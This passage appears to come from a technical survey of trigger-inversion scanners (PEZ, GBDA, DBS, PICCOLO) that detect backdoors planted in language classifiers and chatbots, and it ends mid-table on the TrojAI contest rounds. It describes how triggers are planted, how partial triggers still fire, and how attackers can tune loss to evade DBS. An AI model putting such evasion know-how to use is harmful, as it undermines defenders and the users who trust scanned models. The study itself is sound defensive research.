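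Liu and colleagues give an example of how an unconstrained search can fail. They took a sentiment classifier whose planted trigger was the word "immensity" and optimized an embedding until it flipped the classifier's prediction on all 20 sample sentences, for an ASR of 1.0. The embedding worked as well as the planted trigger on those sentences, but the closest real word, "lankan", had an ASR of only 0.25 and gave no hint of "immensity". They point out that words take up only a tiny part of the embedding space.

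The nearest word may be close to arbitrary. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) studies continuous prompts, which are embeddings optimized to make a language model perform a task. It hypothesizes that for any text, there is a continuous prompt that works nearly as well as the best one and whose nearest tokens are that text. If something similar holds for triggers, a defender who rounds an embedding to "lankan" has learned very little about what the attacker planted.

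Free embedding search can still help with detection, where the defender doesn't need to name the trigger. *CSO-LLM* uses it only for detection. The search adds one embedding at a time and optimizes each by gradient descent, with a penalty on embeddings that push the model's internal state towards ordinary examples of the target class. On a seven-class topic classifier, it caught 35 of 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged two of ten clean ones. The version that searches real tokens caught 38 and wrongly flagged one. *CSO-LLM* conjectures that the free search does slightly worse because nothing keeps its embeddings close to real tokens, although a gap of three models could easily be chance. On a smaller model, the free search took 20 minutes and the token search took 1,400, so a defender with many models to check might well accept a few more errors.

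### PEZ: continuous vectors, gradients at real tokens

The simplest way to keep a continuous search close to real tokens is to round to the nearest token after every gradient step, but the search often gets stuck. Suppose two tokens lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and the gradient at 0 is −1, so the loss falls towards 1. With a step size of 0.1, the search moves to 0.1, rounds back to 0, and repeats forever.

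Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoid this with a method called PEZ. It keeps a continuous vector $p$ for each position and repeats three steps:

1. Find the real token $p'$ whose embedding is nearest to $p$.
2. Run the model on $p'$ and compute the gradient $g$ there.
3. Update the continuous vector: $p\leftarrow p-\gamma g$, where $\gamma$ is the step size.

In the example, $p$ moves to 0.1, then 0.2, and so on, while the model keeps running on the token at 0. Once $p$ passes 0.5, the nearest token is the one at 1, so the model runs on that instead. The small steps add up because PEZ keeps the continuous vector between steps. Wen and colleagues took the idea from methods for training networks whose weights can only take a few values.

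PEZ never computes the loss at a blend, so a low loss always belongs to a real token sequence. Its gradients are less reliable, because PEZ computes them at $p'$ and applies them to $p$, which may be some distance away and even outside the hull. PEZ also doesn't test a new token before switching to it, so a switch can raise the loss. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) uses PEZ to find text that matches an image, running each search for 3,000 steps and returning the best prompt found. A scanner could likewise return the token sequence with the lowest inversion loss.

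### GBDA: a distribution over tokens

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) treats the softmax weights as probabilities. Its method, the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA), has one row of parameters per position, like a hull search. GBDA adjusts these parameters to lower the average loss of sequences whose tokens are sampled from the probabilities at each position.

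Drawing a token is an all-or-nothing choice with no useful gradient, so GBDA uses an approximation called the Gumbel-softmax. It adds fresh random noise $g_{ij}$ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to every parameter before taking the softmax:

$$\tilde\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big((w_{ij}+g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big((w_{ik}+g_{ik})/T\big)}.$$

Each result is a different blend, still inside the hull. The temperature $T$ controls how close the blends are to real tokens. As $T$ approaches zero, each sample becomes one-hot, and each token appears in proportion to its probability.

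The noise makes the search less likely to settle in a dip in the loss between tokens. In the two-token example with losses of 4 and 4.5, a plain softmax search can settle near the halfway point and feed the model the same low-loss blend at every step. At a low temperature, GBDA would mostly feed in something close to one token or the other, so the average loss would be between 4 and 4.5, and the dip would have little effect on it.

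GBDA still optimizes an approximation, so some of the real token sequences it draws at the end don't work. Guo and colleagues therefore keep drawing sequences and running the model on each until one succeeds or they reach a limit. Used to attack individual texts, GBDA cut BERT's accuracy on a set of news articles from 95.1% to 2.5%. The attack also includes one term that keeps the text fluent and another that keeps it close to its original meaning. A scanner can drop the meaning term.

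GBDA has done less well at finding backdoors. Liu and colleagues extended it to look for one trigger that flips a whole set of sentences. They took the highest-weighted tokens at each position and tested them individually and in combination. Their version classified between 65% and 79% of sentiment models correctly, depending on the dataset, and performed especially poorly on trigger words that span several tokens. In *CSO-LLM*'s experiments on 40 backdoored topic classifiers, GBDA recovered none of the planted tokens. UAT, which runs the model only on real tokens, recovered the trigger from 12 of the 20 models with one-token triggers.

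## Lowering the temperature to reach real tokens

A search of the full hull has to end at real tokens that still give a low loss. Dynamic bound-scaling (DBS), which Shen and colleagues presented in July 2022, does this by changing the softmax temperature. It starts at a high temperature, where blends are easy to adjust, and lowers it only while the loss stays low. If the loss is too high, DBS raises the temperature and continues from a randomly altered position.

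### What temperature does to the weights

Like GBDA, DBS divides every parameter by the temperature $T$ before taking the softmax, but it doesn't add noise at this step. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens whose parameters at one trigger position are 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

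The ratio between two tokens' weights is $e^{(w_a-w_b)/T}$, so halving the temperature $T$ squares the ratio. If one token in BERT's vocabulary has a parameter 10 above all the others, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises that token's weight from 0.42 to 0.99994.

Lowering the temperature doesn't remove any blends from the hull. In the invented example with tokens A, B and C, the best blend gives A a weight of 0.83 and B a weight of 0.17. At temperature 1, A's parameter is then 1.6 above B's. If the temperature drops to 0.25 and the parameters stay the same, A's weight rises to 0.998 and the loss goes from 2.42 to 2.50, which is the loss of A itself. But the search could return to the old blend by shrinking the difference between the two parameters to 0.4.

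In practice, blends are hard to hold at a low temperature because each optimization step changes the weights a lot. Shen and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.5 with Adam, a common optimizer, so a parameter can easily move by 0.5 in one step. Starting from the best blend at temperature 1, raising or lowering A's lead by 0.5 moves A's weight to 0.89 or 0.75, respectively. At temperature 0.25, the same changes move it to 0.97 or 0.40.

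DBS doesn't start at a low temperature because the search would then tend to end at a real token with a high loss. Shen and colleagues plotted the loss of a backdoored model at a low temperature and found many steep peaks, which lead the search to such tokens.

### The algorithm

DBS optimizes ten trigger positions at once, for 200 epochs (rounds of optimization). The defender chooses a bound on the loss, $\beta'$. This bound only steers the search, and the defender uses a separate threshold afterwards to decide whether the model is backdoored. Every few epochs, DBS does the following:

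1. Compare the current inversion loss with $\beta'$.
2. If the loss is below $\beta'$, halve the temperature.
3. Otherwise, multiply the temperature by 5, up to a maximum of 2, and add random noise to every parameter.
4. If the weights are one-hot at every position and the loss is below $\beta'$, save the sequence as the best trigger so far.

A softmax never gives a weight of exactly 1, so the one-hot test in step 4 relies on the computer's rounding. Here is a run with invented losses and a bound of 0.5:

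| Check | Temperature | Loss | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | Halve the temperature |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.20 | Halve the temperature |
| 3 | 0.25 | 3.10 | Multiply by 5 and add noise |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.10 | Halve the temperature |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.15 | Halve the temperature |
| 6 | 0.3125 | 0.20 | Save the trigger if it is one-hot, then halve again |

By the second check, the search has probably settled on a blend that has no good token nearby. This becomes clear at the third check, because the weights are now close to one-hot and the loss has jumped. If the fourth check had also failed, the temperature would have risen to its maximum of 2.

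Shen and colleagues describe this slightly differently in their text, saying that DBS first tries noise alone, raises the temperature only if that fails, and returns to the last temperature at which the loss was low enough. The published algorithm adds noise and raises the temperature at the same time, and it doesn't store earlier temperatures. In the run above, it goes to 1.25, a temperature it had never used.

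They also call backtracking more moderate than restarting the whole search. But the noise is large. It comes from a normal distribution with a spread setting of 10, so it moves a typical parameter by about 3 if 10 is the variance, or about 10 if it is the standard deviation. An ordinary step moves a parameter by around 0.5, so the noise may erase most of the search's old position.

When DBS searches for triggers in a sentiment classifier, it also uses a clean sentiment model to keep out obvious sentiment words, which Wallace and colleagues excluded too. A defender without a clean model for the task can't do this.

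### Whether the planted trigger is the best solution

DBS relies on the premise that the planted trigger has the lowest loss at every temperature. If so, the search can narrow its focus step by step without losing the trigger. Shen and colleagues present this as a key observation and illustrate it with a drawing of the loss at three temperatures, but they don't prove it.

Part of the premise is true by definition, because the loss at a real token doesn't depend on the temperature and every positive temperature allows the same blends. A trigger that has the lowest loss in the hull at one positive temperature therefore has it at all of them.

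There is no proof that the planted trigger has the lowest loss. Poisoning trains the model to have a low loss on the attacker's token sequence, but the loss can be even lower at a blend or at another sequence. In the three-token example, the best blend beats every real token. Trigger length is also a problem because DBS always looks for ten tokens, while many planted triggers are a single word. A ten-token sequence containing such a trigger must also contain filler, and the best filler may have little to do with the backdoor. For triggers longer than ten tokens, Shen and colleagues found that some of the tokens were often enough for a high ASR.

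*CSO-LLM* gives a counterexample among real tokens. It planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" in a small sentiment classifier, where the trigger had an ASR of 100%. It then ranked three-token sequences by how far each raised the probability of "positive" above that of "negative", averaged over negative reviews. The planted trigger ranked 1,892nd. Most of the top sequences contained words of praise, which DBS's clean sentiment model is meant to exclude, though several also contained "seriously".

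The gap was small: the best sequence had an average margin of 0.999, and the planted one had 0.988. A scanner that only has to detect the backdoor could use any of these sequences, as long as clean models have no sequence that works as well. The clean model in this experiment did have one, with a margin of 0.997. The premise matters much more for recovering the attacker's trigger, because a search that minimized the loss perfectly would return a different sequence.

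### What a high loss means

In most optimization problems, there is no way to tell whether a low point is the lowest one. DBS assumes that trigger search is an exception, because poisoning minimizes the loss on triggered text. The planted trigger must therefore have a very small loss, and a search that ends at a high loss must have ended in the wrong place, so DBS raises the temperature whenever the loss is above the bound.

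Shen and colleagues derive this from the training objective, but the objective doesn't guarantee how far the loss falls, which depends on when training stops and how much poisoned data there is. The defender also measures the loss on different sentences from the ones the attacker used.

A very low average loss implies a high ASR, but a trigger with a high ASR can still have a high average loss. With two labels, a sentence flips when the target's probability exceeds one half, so its loss is below about 0.69. If the average loss is 0.1, at most 14% of the sentences can have failed to flip. But suppose a trigger flips 19 of 20 sentences and the remaining sentence has a loss of 10. That sentence alone adds 0.5 to the average, so a strict bound on the average loss would reject a trigger with an ASR of 95%.

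The loss at the planted trigger varies a lot in practice. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that it depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor. They measured about 0.6 in one model and 5.0 in another. With any bound below 5.0, DBS would reject the second model's trigger even if the search found it exactly.

Shen and colleagues tested their premise on models trained to have a higher loss on triggered text. Detection accuracy fell to between 55% and 65% only when the backdoors' ASR also dropped to around half. They conclude that an attacker can't easily have both a high ASR and a loss high enough to evade DBS. This is reassuring, but they used only 20 models per task at each setting, and Yan and colleagues' results suggest the trade-off is less strict.

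DBS can't distinguish a failed search from a clean model with no good trigger, so on a clean model it may keep backtracking until it runs out of epochs. A low loss at a high temperature also doesn't mean that the search has found a trigger. In Shen and colleagues' illustration, the search starts at a blend of tokens with a loss about as low as the trigger's. After lowering the temperature twice, it reaches a real token with a high loss, then backtracks twice before finding the trigger.

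### Loss curves and the ablation

The benefit of backtracking is clearest in the loss plot for the backdoored question-answering model on which neither ASCC nor UAT settled at a low loss. DBS, like ASCC, settled on bad blends early in the search, but after backtracking it escaped them, reached a low loss, and recovered the planted trigger.

DBS also ended at clearly different losses for the backdoored and clean sentiment models that ASCC and UAT had failed to separate. These plots help explain how the methods behave, but they cover three models the researchers picked, and the settings for ASCC and UAT were probably not the best available.

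The ablation, in which Shen and colleagues removed one part of DBS at a time, is better evidence. They used 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each of three tasks. Precision is the share of flagged models that really are backdoored, and recall is the share of backdoored models that the scanner flags. (The paper labels two of the three tasks "QA"; the first is presumably sentiment.)

| Version | Sentiment: precision / recall | Entity recognition: precision / recall | Question answering: precision / recall |
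|---|---|---|---|
| No temperature reduction | 0.559 / 0.950 | 0.581 / 0.900 | 0.563 / 0.900 |
| No backtracking | 1.000 / 0.800 | 0.936 / 0.750 | 1.000 / 0.700 |
| Full DBS | 1.000 / 0.950 | 0.947 / 0.900 | 1.000 / 0.850 |

Temperature reduction is the most important part of DBS. Without it, DBS flagged most of the clean models, and its accuracy was 60% to 63%, not much better than guessing. Recall stayed high because the search could find a low-loss blend of tokens in almost any model, so it flagged nearly all the backdoored ones too. The full version of DBS flagged only one of the 60 clean models.

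Backtracking has a smaller effect. With it, DBS caught 54 out of 60 backdoored models instead of 45, a gain of three in each task. Without it, the temperature keeps falling even after the search has gone wrong, and the search gets stuck at real tokens with a high loss.

The ablation doesn't show how much of this gain comes from raising the temperature and how much from the noise. Shen and colleagues also didn't compare backtracking with the obvious alternative of running the search several times from random starting points. They cite earlier work showing that restarts can speed up simulated annealing, a search method that accepts fewer bad moves as its "temperature" falls. *CSO-LLM* calls DBS "annealing-like", but the temperature in DBS controls how evenly the weights are spread, not whether moves are accepted.

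### Later use and criticism

DBS became a standard baseline for later scanners. It was right about 90% to 98% of the time on the classifiers from the US contests, but later researchers have had less success with it on other kinds of models and backdoors.

Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *LMSanitator*, studied backdoors planted in a general-purpose model before it has a task. These backdoors have no target label and make the model's internal output match a preset vector. Wei and colleagues report that DBS and PICCOLO, the scanner by Liu and colleagues, struggle to converge on them. They attribute this to sharp peaks in the loss surface around the solution, but they plotted the surface only for PICCOLO and inferred that DBS has the same problem because its search is similar. *CLIBE* (2024) argues that DBS's results on triggers made of sentence structure depend heavily on which clean sentences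 the defender uses.

Shen, who led the development of DBS, also reported its limits in *BAIT*, written with Cheng and colleagues. *BAIT* adapted DBS to search for both the trigger and the target text in a backdoored chatbot model with 7 billion parameters. The loss oscillated for 1,000 iterations, and the search found neither. GCG, PEZ and UAT failed in the same way, so the unknown target is probably a bigger obstacle than the temperature schedule.

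The most direct criticism, from *CSO-LLM*, is that Shen and colleagues never showed that DBS reliably recovers planted triggers. They report one recovery in their loss plots but no overall rate. They did remove most backdoors from their models by training with the triggers DBS found, but this doesn't require an exact match to the planted trigger. In *CSO-LLM*'s own test on 40 backdoored topic classifiers, DBS recovered one of the 80 planted tokens. It detected 15 of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged nine out of ten clean ones.

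This result may understate what DBS can do. The test assumes the defender has no clean model, so DBS probably ran without its safeguard against words that naturally suit the target. *CSO-LLM* also states that no earlier method of this kind had addressed such words, but Shen and colleagues describe this safeguard in their appendix.

Restarting a stuck search can also help it find a wider variety of triggers. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for as many working triggers as possible in models that process code. When its ASR stops improving, the scanner restarts in an unexplored part of the search space. A version without restarts ran much faster but found a less varied set of triggers. DBS backtracks only when the loss is too high, so it has no comparable way to leave a good trigger and look for a different one.

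## Searching over whole words and accepting partial triggers

DBS tries to find a token sequence that works as a trigger. PICCOLO, which Liu and colleagues also presented in 2022, uses a similar search but over whole words instead of tokens, and it can flag a model after finding a single word of a long trigger. Wei and colleagues distinguish the two methods by how they handle false solutions. DBS filters them out by lowering the temperature, and PICCOLO does so by testing whether the model depends on the words it found.

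### Why a token search missed "immensity"

The backdoored sentiment classifier from the "lankan" example shows why PICCOLO works with whole words. Its planted trigger is "immensity", which its tokenizer splits into "im", "men" and "sity". Liu and colleagues used their version of GBDA to search the classifier for three consecutive tokens, and the top tokens were "im", "van" and "duty". These had an ASR of 0.7, compared with 1.0 for the real word. No combination of the ten highest-weighted candidates from each position had an ASR above 0.7.

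The search gave high weights to the same tokens, "im", "van" and "duty", in all three positions, when it should have put "im" in the first, "men" in the second and "sity" in the third. It doesn't link the positions. The token "men" is probably of little use until "im" stands before it and "sity" after it, so the gradient does little to raise its weight in the second position while the other two are still blends.

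### One weight for all the pieces of a word

PICCOLO starts from a dictionary of about 7,000 words and gives each unknown trigger word a vector $x$ with one weight per dictionary word. Two matrix multiplications turn the weights into embeddings:

$$e = x\,M_{\text{w2t}}\,M_{\text{t2e}}.$$

The first matrix, $M_{\text{w2t}}$, is a fixed table that lists each word's tokens as one-hot vectors. Every word gets seven slots, because the longest word in the dictionary has seven tokens, and a meaningless padding token fills the unused slots at the front. For example, the entry for "way" is six padding tokens followed by "way", and the entry for "immensity" is four padding tokens followed by "im", "men" and "sity". The second matrix, $M_{\text{t2e}}$, is the model's ordinary embedding table.

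Suppose the search gives "immensity" a weight of 0.6 and "way" a weight of 0.4. The last three slots are then:

| Slot | Blend |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 "im" + 0.4 padding |
| 6 | 0.6 "men" + 0.4 padding |
| 7 | 0.6 "sity" + 0.4 "way" |

Raising the weight of "immensity" raises the weights of its three tokens equally. No one-hot vector can produce "im", "van", "duty", because no dictionary word consists of those tokens. On this model, the weights of the three correct tokens rose together and the search found the trigger.

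The search still moves through a convex hull, but each corner is now a whole word, represented by seven embeddings of 768 numbers each. Word encoding removes solutions that combine pieces of different words, but the search can still return a blend of whole words, and an even blend of two words matches neither of them. Liu and colleagues assume that the padding doesn't affect the model. If it does, the converted model isn't quite equivalent to the original.

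Liu and colleagues measured the benefit of word encoding on 480 models from round 6 of the US contests, half of them backdoored. PICCOLO's accuracy was 0.907 with word encoding and 0.819 with a token search. The token search missed 46 backdoored models instead of 27 and wrongly flagged 41 clean ones instead of 18. On the GPT models, PICCOLO caught 107 of the 120 backdoored ones either way, but word encoding cut the false alarms from 26 to 12. Liu and colleagues attribute the token search's extra false alarms to token strings that form no word but have a high ASR on clean models. The dictionary therefore helps partly by excluding many of these strings.

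In round 6, 187 models had triggers containing a word made up of several tokens. GBDA missed 70 of them, and PICCOLO caught 59 of those 70. In round 5, GBDA missed 197 of 357 such models, and PICCOLO caught 160 of those 197. PICCOLO's other parts also contributed to these results, so the ablation is a better measure of what word encoding adds.

A search over a dictionary can't return a word that isn't in it. *CSO-LLM* couldn't test PICCOLO on the trigger "mb" for this reason. Many attackers use rare fragments as triggers, and these are unlikely to be in a list of common words. When Liu and colleagues planted triggers made of words outside the list, PICCOLO detected 53% to 58% of the models, compared with 83% to 87% with a longer list that included those words. They stopped at 21,000 words because their graphics card ran out of memory. They describe the original 7,000 words as common, but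 the list includes the uncommon word "immensity", so it may happen to suit the contest's triggers.

### An optimizer that lets several words grow at once

With a softmax, one word can gain weight only if others lose it. Liu and colleagues found this too restrictive because it kept real trigger words from reaching high weights. PICCOLO instead computes each weight separately from a free parameter $z_j$:

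$$x_j=\frac{\tanh(z_j)+1}{2}.$$

The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so each weight stays between 0 and 1 regardless of the other weights. The weights no longer sum to one, so PICCOLO rescales them so that they do every 30 epochs in a run of 100. If three words have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, rescaling makes them 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06. Liu and colleagues call this delayed normalization.

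The method rescales the blend only every 30 epochs, and in between the blend can leave the convex hull and may produce oversized embeddings. This delayed normalization gives the search more freedom when several words of a long trigger each lower the loss. In one model, the trigger was "supposing knowingly screaming immune fixer stances", and "immune" stood out from the other words with delayed normalization but never with rescaling at every epoch.

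When Liu and colleagues replaced PICCOLO's tanh and delayed normalization with GBDA's Gumbel-softmax, accuracy on the round 6 models fell from 0.907 to 0.776. This version caught 174 of the 240 backdoored models, down from 213, and wrongly flagged 42 clean ones, up from 18. Liu and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately, so either could account for most of the gain.

The loss adds three terms to the usual one for the target label. The first favours words that affect the parts of the model's internal state that matter most to the label, and the second discourages giving high weights to several words at once. The third is optional and penalizes words that also flip a clean model's prediction, as DBS's safeguard does.

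PICCOLO searches for two word vectors and keeps the highest-weighted words from each, 10 for DistilBERT and 20 for GPT. It then inserts each of these words, and every pair of them, into the clean sentences. If any word or pair has an attack success rate (ASR) above 0.9, PICCOLO flags the model.

PICCOLO placed at least one planted word in its top 20 for 21 of 24 backdoored models from the round 6 training set, while GBDA did so for six. PICCOLO did much worse on the more recent language models in *CSO-LLM*, where its score for recovering planted triggers never exceeded 6 out of 30.

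### When part of a trigger is enough

A defender doesn't know how long the trigger is. Searching for a long sequence causes false alarms because, as Liu and colleagues note, an optimizer can easily find a long string of words that flips the classification of every sentence, even in a clean model. Searching for a short sequence can find only part of a long trigger, at best.

Part of a trigger often works nearly as well as the whole. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) planted a 14-word sentence as the trigger in a BERT film-review classifier, then inserted pieces of that sentence into reviews.

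| Inserted text | ASR, backdoored model | ASR, clean model |
|---|---|---|
| "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend" (planted trigger) | 96.0% | 6.2% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 94.4% | 6.9% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 92.7% | 6.7% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 39.6% | 5.8% |

Yang and colleagues looked for the reason in the model's attention scores, which measure how much each word contributes when the transformer mixes the words together. At the position the final layer uses to choose a label, the backdoored model's attention was concentrated on the trigger sentence, with almost none on the review. Part of the sentence on its own still attracted a lot of attention, which may be why it was enough to set off the backdoor. The third piece shows that some parts of the sentence matter more than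 others, even among pieces that share the first five words.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that partial triggers also work in chatbot models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. The planted trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, was five tokens long and made the models produce a fixed hostile sentence. The researchers inserted random subsets of these tokens into new prompts, drawing 100 of each size. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model usually needed three or more tokens, and the Phi-4-mini models were less responsive to partial triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or training method, so a defender can't predict how much of the trigger a given model will need. An attacker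 can also train a backdoor to require every word, as Yang and colleagues showed.

The trigger planted in model 22 from round 6 is "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair from it has a high ASR, but the three words "discern belief commentator" do. PICCOLO's search ranked "commentator" only 330th, so a defender would have to test every set of three from the top 330 words to be sure of including it. There are about 5.9 million such sets, or nearly 36 million if word order matters, and the model would have to label a batch of sentences for each.

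A beam search, which builds the phrase one word at a time, takes much less computation but fails on this model. "Discern" isn't especially effective alone, so the search drops it before reaching the combination in which it works.

### Testing whether the model relies on a word

PICCOLO avoids this search by testing whether the model is unusually sensitive to one candidate word, even if that word can't flip a label by itself. Liu and colleagues call this word discriminativity analysis.

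The test uses the vector that the transformer passes to the final layer. In BERT, this is the output at the marker that opens the sentence, and it summarizes the whole text in 768 numbers. For a candidate word $w$ and a target label, PICCOLO does the following:

1. Insert $w$ at random positions in half of a set of ordinary sentences, and run all the sentences through the suspect model to get their summary vectors.
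2. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the 768 numbers to predict whether $w$ is in the sentence. Its weights, $\theta_w$, show how the summary vector encodes the word's presence.
3. Draw random summary vectors. In each one, change a single number to five values between the lowest and highest found in normal text, and record how far the gap between the target's score and the original label's score moves. The average movement is that number's importance, $I_i$.
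4. Multiply each probe weight by the matching importance and add up the results:

$$d_w=\sum_{i=1}^{768}\theta_{w,i}\,I_i.$$

PICCOLO flags the model if $d_w$ is above 170 for any candidate. A large value means that the final layer's choice of label depends on the same numbers that indicate the word's presence.

In model 22, the most likely trigger word was "belief", with a dot product of 193. For a clean model from the same round, the most likely word was "ignite", and its largest dot product for any label was 119. PICCOLO therefore detected the backdoor in model 22 after finding only one of the trigger's seven words, without finding a sequence that worked as a trigger.

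Without this test, PICCOLO's accuracy on the 480 round 6 models fell from 0.907 to 0.769. It caught 145 of the 240 backdoored models instead of 213, and wrongly flagged 16 clean models instead of 18. This is strong evidence that the test works on these models.

PICCOLO works less well when the trigger is ordinary prose. Round 6 phrases are strings of random, mostly rare words, and PICCOLO caught 84% of the models that had one. It caught 68% of the models with round 5 phrases, many of which are meaningful sentences, some with more than 30 words. It missed most of the models whose trigger was a 31-word sentence beginning "An Outside Context Problem was". A sentence made mostly of common words may not contain any word that a model could use to recognize it.

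### Which steps have support

The test relies on two hypotheses. The first is that a linear probe on the summary vector can detect any given word. Liu and colleagues tested this on an ordinary pre-trained BERT with 500 random words, using 3,600 sentences to train each probe and 400 to test it. The average accuracy was over 0.9, and a GPT model gave similar results. This is good evidence, but the figure is an average, so some words may be harder to detect.

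The second hypothesis is that a backdoored classifier resembles the probe for a word in its trigger. The probe is trained on sentences labeled 1 if they contain the word and 0 otherwise. The attacker plants the backdoor by assigning the target label to sentences that contain the trigger and keeping the original labels for the rest. The argument is that if the two training sets are similar, the two classifiers should have similar weights.

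This comparison leaves out most of what the classifier learns. The classifier also has to learn the original task, because its training data includes many clean sentences with the target label. It may also learn to respond only when several trigger words appear together. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one of these words may not be enough to cause a misclassification, since transformers take context into account. The support for the second hypothesis therefore comes from the detection results, not the derivation.

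A probe on its own would be weak evidence. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with a planted trigger that makes them switch from English to French or German. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. PICCOLO's importance scores are meant to fill this gap by recording how far a number can move the label's score, but they don't record the direction.

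Suppose, as an invented example, that the summary vector has two numbers instead of 768, $c_1$ and $c_2$, each ranging from −1 to 1, and that the target's lead over the other label is $2c_1-3c_2$. The importances are then 4 and 6. A word with probe weights $(1,1)$ gets a dot product of 10, although moving the summary vector in that direction lowers the target's lead by 1. A word with weights $(1,-1)$ gets −2, although moving in its direction raises the lead by 5. The missing sign may rarely matter in practice, because the search has already picked out words that favour the target, but the dot product alone doesn't show that a word pushes the model towards the target.

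The threshold of 170 also depends on the scale of a classifier's scores, which makes it less general than it looks. Liu and colleagues chose it empirically, and think of it as the largest dot product that any word has with any clean classifier. But doubling all the scores from a classifier's final layer would double every dot product without changing any sentence's label. The clean model with the value of 119 would then reach 238, and PICCOLO would flag it.

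The ASR threshold can cause the opposite error. Yan and colleagues stopped training some of their backdoored models once the trigger's ASR reached 70%, so even the planted trigger might not reach PICCOLO's cut-off of 90%. Detection would then depend on the discriminativity test. PICCOLO detected almost none of these models on one of the two datasets, but Yan and colleagues didn't establish which part of PICCOLO failed.

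A clean model that relies heavily on one word could also fail the test. For example, a classifier might learn to sort customer emails into "billing" and "other" from data in which nearly every billing email contains "refund". A probe for "refund" would probably depend on many of the same numbers as the classifier. Liu and colleagues' argument applies to this model almost unchanged, because it requires only a strong link between a word and a label in the training data, whether or not an attacker put it there. Anyone who knew the task would understand why "refund" predicts "billing", but a clean model can also learn an accidental link, such as a director's name that appears mostly in favourable reviews. The optional loss term would steer the search away from such a word only if the defender's clean model had learned the same link.

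## Deciding whether a classifier is backdoored, and how often scanners are right

After a trigger search, a scanner needs a rule for deciding whether the classifier is backdoored. PICCOLO uses thresholds for the attack success rate and for its dot product. DBS compares the lowest inversion loss it found with a threshold.

### Two assumptions and a threshold

Let $m_f(y)$ be the lowest inversion loss that the search finds for model $f$ and label $y$. For a model $f$ that has a backdoor with target $y^*$, the first assumption of Shen and colleagues is then:

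$$m_f(y^*)\ll m_f(y)\quad\text{for every } y\neq y^*.$$

The second compares $f$ with a clean model $g$:

$$\min_y m_f(y)\ll \min_y m_g(y).$$

The scanner then flags a model if $\min_y m_f(y)$ is below a threshold $\beta$. In an invented example, a backdoored sentiment classifier has lowest losses of 0.04 for "positive" and 1.6 for "negative", and a clean one has 0.9 and 1.2. Any $\beta$ between 0.04 and 0.9 separates the two models, and the backdoored model's low loss for "positive" identifies it as the target label.

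The first assumption isn't enough to decide whether a sentiment classifier is backdoored. Neural Cleanse, the image scanner, looks for a label that is much easier to reach than the rest, but this only works if there are enough labels to show what is normal. With two labels, one is always easier to reach than the other. DBS therefore relies on the second assumption, which requires other models for comparison.

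Shen and colleagues set the threshold $\beta$ separately for each task, using a quarter of the public training models. For sentiment that was only 12 models, so one unusual clean model could have moved the threshold a lot. Even so, DBS correctly classified 95.8% of the sentiment training models and 95.4% of the test models. For question answering, accuracy fell from 97.5% on the training models to 90.5% on the test models. The test figures are more reliable because the training figures include the models used to set the threshold.

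A threshold that suits one kind of backdoor may not suit another. Shen and colleagues also tested DBS on three published attacks, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each. With a threshold of $\beta=0.3$, DBS classified 95% of the models correctly when the trigger was a sentence structure and 100% when it was a pattern of synonyms. For backdoors that respond only to a complete phrase, they used $\beta=1$ and got 87.5%. They give these thresholds alongside plots of the same models' losses, so the accuracies are probably higher than they would be if the thresholds had been set before seeing the losses. A defender who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect has to choose one threshold in advance.

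DBS repeats its search for each kind of trigger that the contest organisers used, and flags a model if any search succeeds. The entity-recognition round had nine kinds, which differed in features such as the target and where in the text the trigger worked. Repeating the search catches more backdoors, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If each of nine independent searches had a 2% chance of a false alarm, the scanner would flag about 17% of clean models. Outside a contest, the defender doesn't have a list of the possible kinds of trigger.

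### What false alarms and misses cost

When a scanner misses a backdoor, the user deploys a model that an attacker can control and trusts it more because of the scan. A false alarm leads the user to discard a clean model, or to retrain it and needlessly lose some accuracy. Raising $\beta$ reduces misses and increases false alarms.

About half of the contest models had backdoors, but the share among models that people download is presumably much smaller, so false alarms matter more in practice than in the contest. In round 6, PICCOLO caught 89% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 7.5% of the clean ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 downloadable models have backdoors. At the same error rates, PICCOLO would catch about 89 of them and wrongly flag about 740 clean models, so only about one flagged model in nine would have a backdoor. About 0.12% of the models that passed would have backdoors,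 compared with 1% of all 10,000. A flag would therefore justify examining a model more closely, but not accusing its maker.

### The TrojAI language rounds

The contests were part of TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. NIST ran the evaluations. Reese and colleagues report that the organisers produced 19,264 models, roughly half of them backdoored, for tasks that ranged from recognising images to detecting malware. Six rounds covered the three standard language tasks:

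| Round | Task | Training models | Test models | Holdout models | Best inversion ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (March 2021) | Sentiment | 1,656 | 504 | 504 | 0.95 |
| 6 (April 2021) | Sentiment | 48 | 480 | 480 | 0.94 |
| 7 (May 2021) | Entity recognition | 192 | 384 | 384 | 0.92 |
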